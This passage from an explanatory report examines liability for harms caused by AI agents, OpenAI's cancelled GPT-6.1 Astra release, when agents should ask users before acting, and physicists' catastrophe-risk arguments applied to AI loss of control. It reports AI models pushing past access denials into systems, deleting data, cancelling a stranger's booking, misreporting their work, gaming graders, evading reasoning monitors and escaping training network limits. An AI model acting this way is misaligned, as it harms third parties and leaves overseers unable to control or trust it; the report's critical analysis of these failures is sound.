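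L has to be the average loss across all possible outcomes, which can be much larger than the loss in a typical case. Suppose 99% of break-ins cost $100,000 each, and 1% reach sensitive records and cost $500 million. The average is 0.99 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $500 million, or about $5.1 million. With a 5% chance of a break-in, the expected loss is about $255,000, so the company has a duty to take the $200,000 precaution. If it considered only the typical break-in, it would calculate an expected loss of $5,000 and skip the precaution. For the same reason, the small direct damage in the Medicare case does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

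P and B also have to cover the same activity. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so the chance that any one of them involves a break-in may be tiny. But if one safeguard covers every run, its cost per run is tiny too. A company that compares the risk of a single run with the cost of protecting the whole programme will nearly always conclude that it owes nothing.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and expanded its monitoring, which shows that both measures were feasible. This does not prove that OpenAI was negligent to operate without them in June, when it had less evidence of the risk. Under the NSW Act, taking a precaution after an incident is not in itself an admission of liability. A company can also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In that case, B is the full value the release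 would have had.

The test is weak because courts rarely know the numbers. Hand admitted in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that only the burden of care can ever be estimated as a quantity, and often not even that. Judges mostly use the formula as a reminder of what to weigh. It is least useful for harms that have never happened, because P then has to be estimated by argument alone.

### Strict liability

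Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The victim has to prove the damage and its cause, but not that anyone was careless.

In the example where the precaution cost $200,000 and the expected loss was $100,000, a company that only wants to save money will skip the precaution under either rule. Under negligence, the company has done nothing wrong, so the victims bear the loss, whereas under strict liability it compensates them. The stranger at the gym would have had a better claim under strict liability, because nobody would have needed to show which of the four parties had been careless.

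The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the rules also affect whether the company goes ahead. Suppose the training run would earn $80,000. Under negligence, the company keeps the $80,000 and outsiders lose $100,000 on average, so the run leaves people as a whole $20,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the company expects to lose $20,000, so it cancels the run.

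That result depends on the company receiving all the benefit. If the run would also produce medical knowledge worth $50,000 to other people, society would be $30,000 better off overall, but strict liability would still deter the company from going ahead. Strict liability can also give victims less reason to take care. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Many legal systems address this problem by reducing compensation when the victim was also careless.

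Strict liability has a practical advantage in cases like this one because the AI company usually holds the evidence of carelessness. Services Australia can tell what happened to its server but cannot easily find out which safeguards OpenAI had switched off or what its staff knew. But Australian courts have moved away from strict liability. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), the High Court made an old strict liability rule, which covered dangerous substances escaping from land, part of the ordinary law of negligence.

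Neither rule deters a company much when the damage is small or when it is too large for the company to pay. The Medicare intrusion did little measurable damage, so a civil claim might have recovered only the cost of the investigation. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay at most 1% of it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the risk the company had taken. Courts would then have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, which Hand thought nobody could measure.

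### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

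A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. For software, courts must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. Three changes matter most for agents:

- Destroyed or corrupted data counts as damage, unless the owner used it for professional purposes.
- A developer remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply needed security updates, while the software is under its control.
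- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty and shows that a defect is likely.

Developers keep some defences, including that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

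The directive has been in force since December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. If a country misses that deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

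Even in Europe, the new rules would have done little for the victims in the cases so far. Only individuals can claim, so PocketOS and Services Australia could not. The rules cover only products on the market, and OpenAI's experimental model never was. They also exclude data used for work, such as Baude's lecture notes, and a lost place on a waiting list is neither an injury nor damage to property or data. Someone whose agent wiped the only copies of their family photographs would have the clearest case for compensation.

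## GPT-6.1 Astra, a release cancelled because the model overstepped

On 28 September 2026, the same week it apologised to Australia for the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because, in OpenAI's own tests, the model did things that users had not authorised. The company acted before any customer had used the model, whereas courts and regulators usually act after somebody has suffered harm.

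According to The Irish Times, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The company wanted the model to carry out complex tasks with less human help.

### What the tests found

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on both points.

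According to Mint's summary of the original Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Press reports call this deception. Some of it may have been, but a model can also give a false account because it has lost track of its steps, and the published descriptions don't distinguish between the two.

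The model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said "there's a trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult.

Jain's statement gave no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model overstepped in one in 10 tasks or one in 10,000. They know more about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. It also passed the test based on the Hugging Face intrusion.

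But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. A model can therefore stay within scope on one test and do worse than its predecessors on another. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

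### Why persistence works against scope

An agent should try again or look for the information elsewhere when a web page fails to load, but it should usually stop when the page shows "access denied". Getting past either obstacle helps the agent finish more tasks, so a developer that rewards only finished tasks will train it to push past both, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare portal.

Developers can also penalise overstepping. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model's behaviour at the end of training depends on its reward signals and on how much weight each one has. The weights are hard to set. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing for giving up. A grader catches half of all oversteps and subtracts p points for each one it catches. If there is a chance s that an obstacle is a genuine refusal, then pushing past it earns,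 on average,

1 − 0.5 × s × p

With a penalty of 4 points, the agent does better to push on whenever s is below 50%, but with a penalty of 20, only when s is below 10%. The higher penalty prevents more break-ins, but it also makes the agent give up at obstacles that have a 20% chance of being a refusal. Four out of five of those are ordinary faults, so users will call the agent lazy.

The trade-off becomes less sharp as the agent gets better at telling a fault from a refusal. If it could always tell, any penalty above 2 points would make it stop at every refusal and persist everywhere else. When it can't tell, it can ask. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also stayed within scope better, which suggests that training can improve both at once.

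### When an agent should ask

Suppose there is a chance q that the user does not want an action, and the loss would be L if the agent took it anyway. Interrupting the user costs c. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is q × L. If it asks, the user pays c and, if attentive, refuses the unwanted actions and approves the rest. Asking is therefore cheaper when

q × L > c, which is the same as q > c / L

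The table sets c at $2, roughly the value of a few minutes of somebody's time.

| Loss if the action is unwanted | The agent should ask once q passes | Unwanted actions in a million at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 40% | 400,000 |
| $200 | 1% | 10,000 |
| $50,000 (deleted data) | 0.004% | 40 |

An agent that follows the rule perfectly can still do a lot of damage. If it carries out a million deletions without asking, each just at the last threshold, 40 people lose $50,000 each. That adds up to $2 million, the same as the cost of asking a million questions, so the two policies are equally good under the formula. Many people would disagree, because losing $50,000 can ruin a small business, while answering a question is a small burden. If a developer counted each large loss as five times its dollar value, the threshold would fall to 0.0008% and the number of losses to eight.

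A good undo function has the opposite effect. If the hosting company keeps deleted data for 30 days and restoring it costs $100 in staff time, L falls from $50,000 to $100 and the threshold rises from 0.004% to 2%. The agent can then do far more work without interrupting anyone.

OpenAI gives similar advice to companies that build on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it released in November instead. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. They tell it to stop and ask if the scope changes significantly, if it is blocked or if the user has to make a decision, and to check in before doing anything irreversible or destructive. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer,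 which reduces c.

Giving up is usually worse than asking. If a deletion is worth $100 to the user and there is a 1% chance that it is unwanted, an agent that gives up loses $99 on average to avoid asking a question that costs $2. So an agent with a user nearby rarely has to choose between laziness and overstepping. The choice is harder for an agent that works overnight, because a question may go unanswered for eight hours.

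### Where the rule fails

The agent has to estimate q, and it may be badly wrong. PocketOS's agent apparently thought there was almost no chance that it was deleting live data. By the 3/n rule of thumb, a developer would need about 75,000 harmless deletions to show that q is below 0.004%. Underestimating q also costs much more than overestimating it. An agent that overestimates q wastes $2 on a needless question, but one that puts q at 0.003% when it is really 3% saves $2 and causes an expected loss of $1,500.

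For irreversible actions, a fixed instruction to ask the user first is safer than having the agent calculate whether to proceed. The agent still has to recognise that the action is irreversible, but it no longer has to guess how likely the user is to object.

Asking also does no good if the user approves everything. If r is the share of unwanted actions that the user catches, asking is worthwhile only when r × q × L > c. Suppose a user who gets five questions a day catches 90% of unwanted actions, while a user who gets 200 catches 10%. Each is asked about a deletion that has a 0.1% chance of destroying $50,000 of data. The question reduces the expected loss from $50 to $5 for the first user, but only to $45 for the second. An agent that keeps asking about $5 mistakes therefore leaves its user with less attention for questions like the one about the deletion.

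Users also need a truthful description of what they are approving, so GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults are worse together than apart. Someone who approves "tidying up old storage" has had no chance to object to the deletion of a live database. Users need a truthful report afterwards too. Railway's customers now have 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but a customer whose agent reports that it deleted nothing will let the time run out.

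A more basic difficulty is whose losses L should include. When the gym agent cancelled a stranger's place on the waiting list, its user, Andrew, lost nothing. If L includes only the user's losses, it is zero, and the agent never has a reason to ask. If L also includes the stranger's loss, say $15 for the place, and the stranger was almost certain to object, then q × L is about $15 and the agent should ask. But it would be asking Andrew, who has no right to give the place away, so his "yes" would not make the cancellation acceptable. The rule can help an agent decide when to check with its user about things that belong to the user, but it cannot extend the agent's scope to things that belong to somebody else.

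### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had got worse and to keep refining it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of safety tests comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported what it had done. The comparison is not with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does not show how much the new model improved on that one. It suggests that OpenAI mostly reversed the overstepping but had not fully solved the problem with honest reporting.

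GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so the scores could make the newer model look better behaved than it is. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, but that goes further than the evidence.

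An outside test was more favourable. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often models exploit a flaw in their grading to score well without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. But a model that rarely exploits grading flaws could still overstep in other ways, such as by cancelling a stranger's booking.

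The model got more useful over the same period. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If its scope results did stay level, OpenAI made the model more useful without making it less restrained.

Among other changes, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during training and testing. Monitoring still depends on people responding quickly to alerts. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got through a gap in its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

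### Was it a costly decision?

On a favourable reading, the cancellation shows that a developer can weigh these harms for itself. OpenAI tested whether the model stayed within scope and reported honestly, got bad results, and gave up a more persistent model the day before its annual developers' conference. It had done worse in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had to start withdrawing the update three days later, and admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch. In September 2026 it caught Astra's problems before release, and Jain said the bar for releasing a model to users was "extremely high".

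A sceptic would answer that the decision cost OpenAI little. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had introduced two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, a spokesperson said more would follow soon. OpenAI therefore gave up only the extra income GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned before its replacement was ready.

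Releasing the model, however, could have been very expensive. The Australian prime minister had announced the Medicare intrusion four days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Alabama was investigating the company over Hugging Face. If GPT-6.1 Astra had then broken into another company's systems, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had released a model it knew was prone to overstepping. On this reading, commercial pressure also favoured caution, so it was not outweighed.

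The sceptical reading fits the circumstances better, though Jain's reasons may still have been sincere. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it only weakly suggests that they would stop one worth billions of dollars.

The November release was a harder test. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released a model that was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of its reports, a fault similar to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder this time, and better monitoring may have made up for it. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard. To tell which, outsiders would need both models' results on the same test and the score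 that OpenAI required.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours of publishing it. One of them, the share of answers in which the model made something up (its hallucination rate), went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. These may have been honest corrections, but nobody would have to take a developer's word for its results if it announced its pass mark before testing and let an outside laboratory run the tests.

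## Physicists who checked whether their experiments could destroy the world

OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra before deciding whether to release it, because a model that oversteps in a test usually does limited damage. Some dangers don't allow a trial run. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb, and later those who built the largest particle colliders, had to judge from theory and indirect observations alone whether their experiments might destroy the Earth.

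### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to plan an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. The explosion would be hot enough to force atomic nuclei together, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy made more of the surrounding nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

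Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe stayed behind and calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates at each temperature and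 called their ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

The reaction could sustain itself only if the ratio of the energy the air loses to the energy fusion supplies fell below 1. At lower temperatures, the air loses energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplies it. The ratio shrinks as the temperature rises but never drops below 1.6, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 essay that works through the report. It reaches that minimum only at about 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to millions of degrees.

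The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, so the real safety margin was probably larger than 60%. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two nuclei would fuse if they hit each other hard enough. This gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns, a unit used in nuclear physics. Later measurements suggest that the real figure never exceeds 1 barn. Energy production is proportional to the target area, so this correction raises the safety factor from 1.6 to at least 3.2.

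The bomb would also have had to heat a large enough ball of air. Fusing nitrogen throws out fast helium nuclei, which travel about 57 metres before they give up their energy. In a smaller ball of hot air, most of them would escape and the reaction would die out. The Trinity bomb was about 100 million times too weak to heat a large enough ball to the required temperature.

The physicists disagreed about how certain they could be. Bethe said he had been "completely certain" at the Trinity test. But Wiescher and Langanke argue that no one could have ruled out ignition at the time, because the fusion rate had not been measured. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. The 1946 report ends with a call for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the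 early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the fusion rate and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

### Compton's three in a million

According to a popular story, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this after interviewing him in 1959. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower.

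There are good reasons to doubt this. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible, "not a matter of probabilities". The 1946 report compares two rates and finds that one is always larger, so it does not produce a probability.

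The number also varies between retellings, and the highest version is 90 times the lowest. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), an AI paper that calls the story apocryphal, gives it as three in 100,000.

Even if Compton did set the limit, it was lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

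The story still comes up in arguments about AI. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Manhattan Project scientists thought their test might ignite the atmosphere and ran it anyway. Zhao feared that an arms race would lead AI developers to take similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* replies that the physicists had ruled out the danger before the test. That is closer to the truth, but the calculation they relied on still lacked a key measurement.

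### Strange matter and cosmic rays

A particle collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started at CERN near Geneva in 2008, people asked whether the collisions could do any of three things:

- Tip empty space into a lower-energy state. A bubble of this "true vacuum" would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
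- Create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. It might convert the whole planet into more of the same.
- Create a tiny black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists what would have to be true for a strangelet to be deadly. Stable strange matter must exist, and some strangelets must have a negative charge, because a positive one would repel nuclei and stop growing. RHIC must be able to make a negative one. That strangelet must survive being slowed by the surrounding matter, then keep fusing with nuclei until it has consumed the Earth. Glashow and Wilson, physicists quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), thought it conceivable that strangelets exist but "exceedingly unlikely" that RHIC could make them.

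Theory alone was too uncertain to settle the question, so the reviewers also used evidence from astronomy. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years, many of them with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could set off a disaster, they should already have destroyed the Moon.

This argument has a gap because debris flies onwards at great speed when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, whereas some debris is nearly at rest when two beams collide head-on. A strangelet that would break up while slowing down inside the Moon might survive if a collider produced it at a low enough speed. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and some would end up inside newly forming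 stars and make them explode. Because astronomers see few stellar explosions, the three physicists concluded that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, accepted the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets but not the claim that astronomical evidence separately guaranteed safety. The bound that Dar and colleagues had calculated from that evidence depended on assumptions about which collisions make strangelets, how fast they move, how stable they are and how they interact with nuclei, although they had called it "a safe and stringent upper bound". In a later revision of their report, Brookhaven's own reviewers acknowledged that every bound based on astronomy could fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, and said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable.

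With 6.5 billion people alive, a two-in-a-billion annual risk of destroying the world amounts to 13 expected deaths a year. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. But few laboratories would get permission for an experiment if they could show only that it would kill no more than 13 bystanders a year.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the argument. Even if planets were often destroyed, everyone still alive would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to avoid this problem. If planets were destroyed often, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which is more reassuring than the old one. But by then RHIC had already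 been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

The LHC's years of safe operation since then add little evidence that it is safe. If it carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster each year, it would still have had a 99.998% chance of running for 17 years without one, almost the same as if the risk were zero.

### Three defences against a black hole

Most physicists expected any black hole from the LHC to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had ever observed this. Giddings and Mangano, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), therefore asked what would happen if it did not evaporate. Their case has three layers:

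1. Several different physical theories predict that such a black hole would decay almost immediately.
2. If it did not decay, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them. Since the Earth is still here, charged ones must be harmless.
3. If it somehow lost its charge as well, it could pass straight through the Earth when a cosmic ray made it, so the Earth's survival would prove nothing. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to catch it. Any black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would eat these stars even faster, yet astronomers see very old ones. The remaining kinds would need longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last.

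The third layer repairs the cosmic-ray argument by using targets that stop fast particles. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It objects that when a probability is so low, the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger.

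### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So

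P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the risk if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the risk if it is flawed. Of these quantities, a safety report normally gives only P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

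P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had used Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would still be about one in a million.

The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. If the reported risk is 10%, the same chance of a flaw hardly changes it. A flaw can make an estimate of one in a billion far too low, but too high by at most one in a billion.

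One in a thousand may underestimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

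### How good physicists get it wrong

Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into three kinds. A *calculation* can be wrong, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. A *model* can leave something out. The underlying *theory* can be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity keeps its interior warm.

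On 1 March 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. The designers at Los Alamos had expected 4 to 8 million. They had treated one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, as if it would play no part, but it supplied much of the energy. This was an error in their model that perfect arithmetic would not have fixed, though it is often described as a calculation error. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

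Castle Bravo is strong evidence that experts can make a serious mistake about a dangerous experiment in a field they know well, but weaker evidence that the atmosphere was ever in danger. The designers were wrong by a factor of two to four, while the Trinity bomb was too weak to ignite the air by a factor of about 100 million. An error as large as Castle Bravo's could have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 but would have made little difference to the margin of 100 million.

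### Is the second number invented?

Independent arguments are the best protection against a flaw in any one of them. If each of Giddings and Mangano's three layers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Arguments that share an assumption offer less protection. If there were a one-in-100,000 chance that a shared assumption was wrong and undermined all three layers, the chance of total failure would be at least one in 100,000, even after adding more layers that relied on the same assumption.

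The first and third layers are fairly independent, since one rests on theories of how black holes decay and the other mainly on the observed ages of stars. The argument that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere also had independent support. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe pointed out that the material around an atomic explosion is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be rarer there. His point does not depend on the calculation of X-ray losses.

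A harder objection concerns P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. The one in a thousand in the example is not a measurement, and the result depends on it almost entirely:

| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One in ten | About one in 10,000 |
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About two in a billion |
| One in a trillion | About one in a billion |

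Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they ask how low that probability would have to be. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must then be below about 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume the probability was that low without a supporting argument, and wanted further analysis by a group that included people from outside physics.

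This shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter. Most flaws in a safety argument don't make a disaster likely. If Dar and colleagues had misestimated how many stars explode, a disaster would still require strangelets to exist, carry a negative charge and survive. A physicist could reasonably put the risk given a flaw far below 0.15% on those grounds. But this is the kind of extra argument that Ord and colleagues asked for, and somebody would have to check it for flaws too.

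Some people object that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which they might cause a disaster. The reply doesn't resolve a related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a mechanism with a tiny probability but stakes large enough to outweigh that low probability.

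The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

### A Compton constant for AI

Twenty years after correcting the collider argument, Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that people will lose control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at everything. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which he wrote with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this probability the *Compton constant*. Tegmark puts it at about 90%. He told the Guardian, in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*, that the companies' calculation should be rigorous.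 PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create political pressure for safety rules. By July 2026 no company had published a figure, according to gcoleman86 (2026), in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up*.

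The paper suggests that researchers begin by measuring how well a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, seeing how the success rate changes as the gap widens, and extending the curve to systems that don't exist yet. They would also need to know how often the danger recurs. If a company hands control to a new system every month, and each handover carries a 1% risk of losing control permanently, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Bombs are different because how readily nitrogen fuses doesn't change from month to month, so physicists didn't have to worry about it again once they had measured it.

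The main objection to a Compton constant is that AI has no settled theory to calculate it from. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew how strongly nuclei repel each other and how quickly hot electrons lose energy. Nobody has comparable equations for predicting from a model's training whether it will later escape control. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough expert judgements.

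That is a good reason to estimate the risk, but not to treat the estimate as a safety argument like the physicists'. Suppose a company calculates a 1% chance of losing control, but there is a 50% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The total risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Ten of those percentage points come from the guess about the risk if the argument is flawed, so a regulator who saw only the 1% estimate would learn very little about the danger.

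A company could still borrow some of the physicists' habits. It could exaggerate the danger wherever it was unsure, as the 1946 report did, and publish its assumptions so that outsiders like Kent could challenge them. Ord and colleagues recommend using two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and another to look for faults in the assessment. They also suggest testing a method on smaller and more common accidents. Collider physicists had no small strangelet accidents to learn from, but AI companies have many cases of agents deleting files or breaking into systems without authorisation. A company could publish a forecast of how many such incidents its agents will cause next year. If the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, nobody should trust the company's estimate of the risk from superintelligence.

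## Pascal's mugging and harms that are only argued for

A critic can always suggest another way a safety argument might be flawed. Under the calculation by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, a laboratory may have to worry about such a flaw, however unlikely, if the possible disaster is large enough. Philosophers study this difficulty through *Pascal's mugging*.

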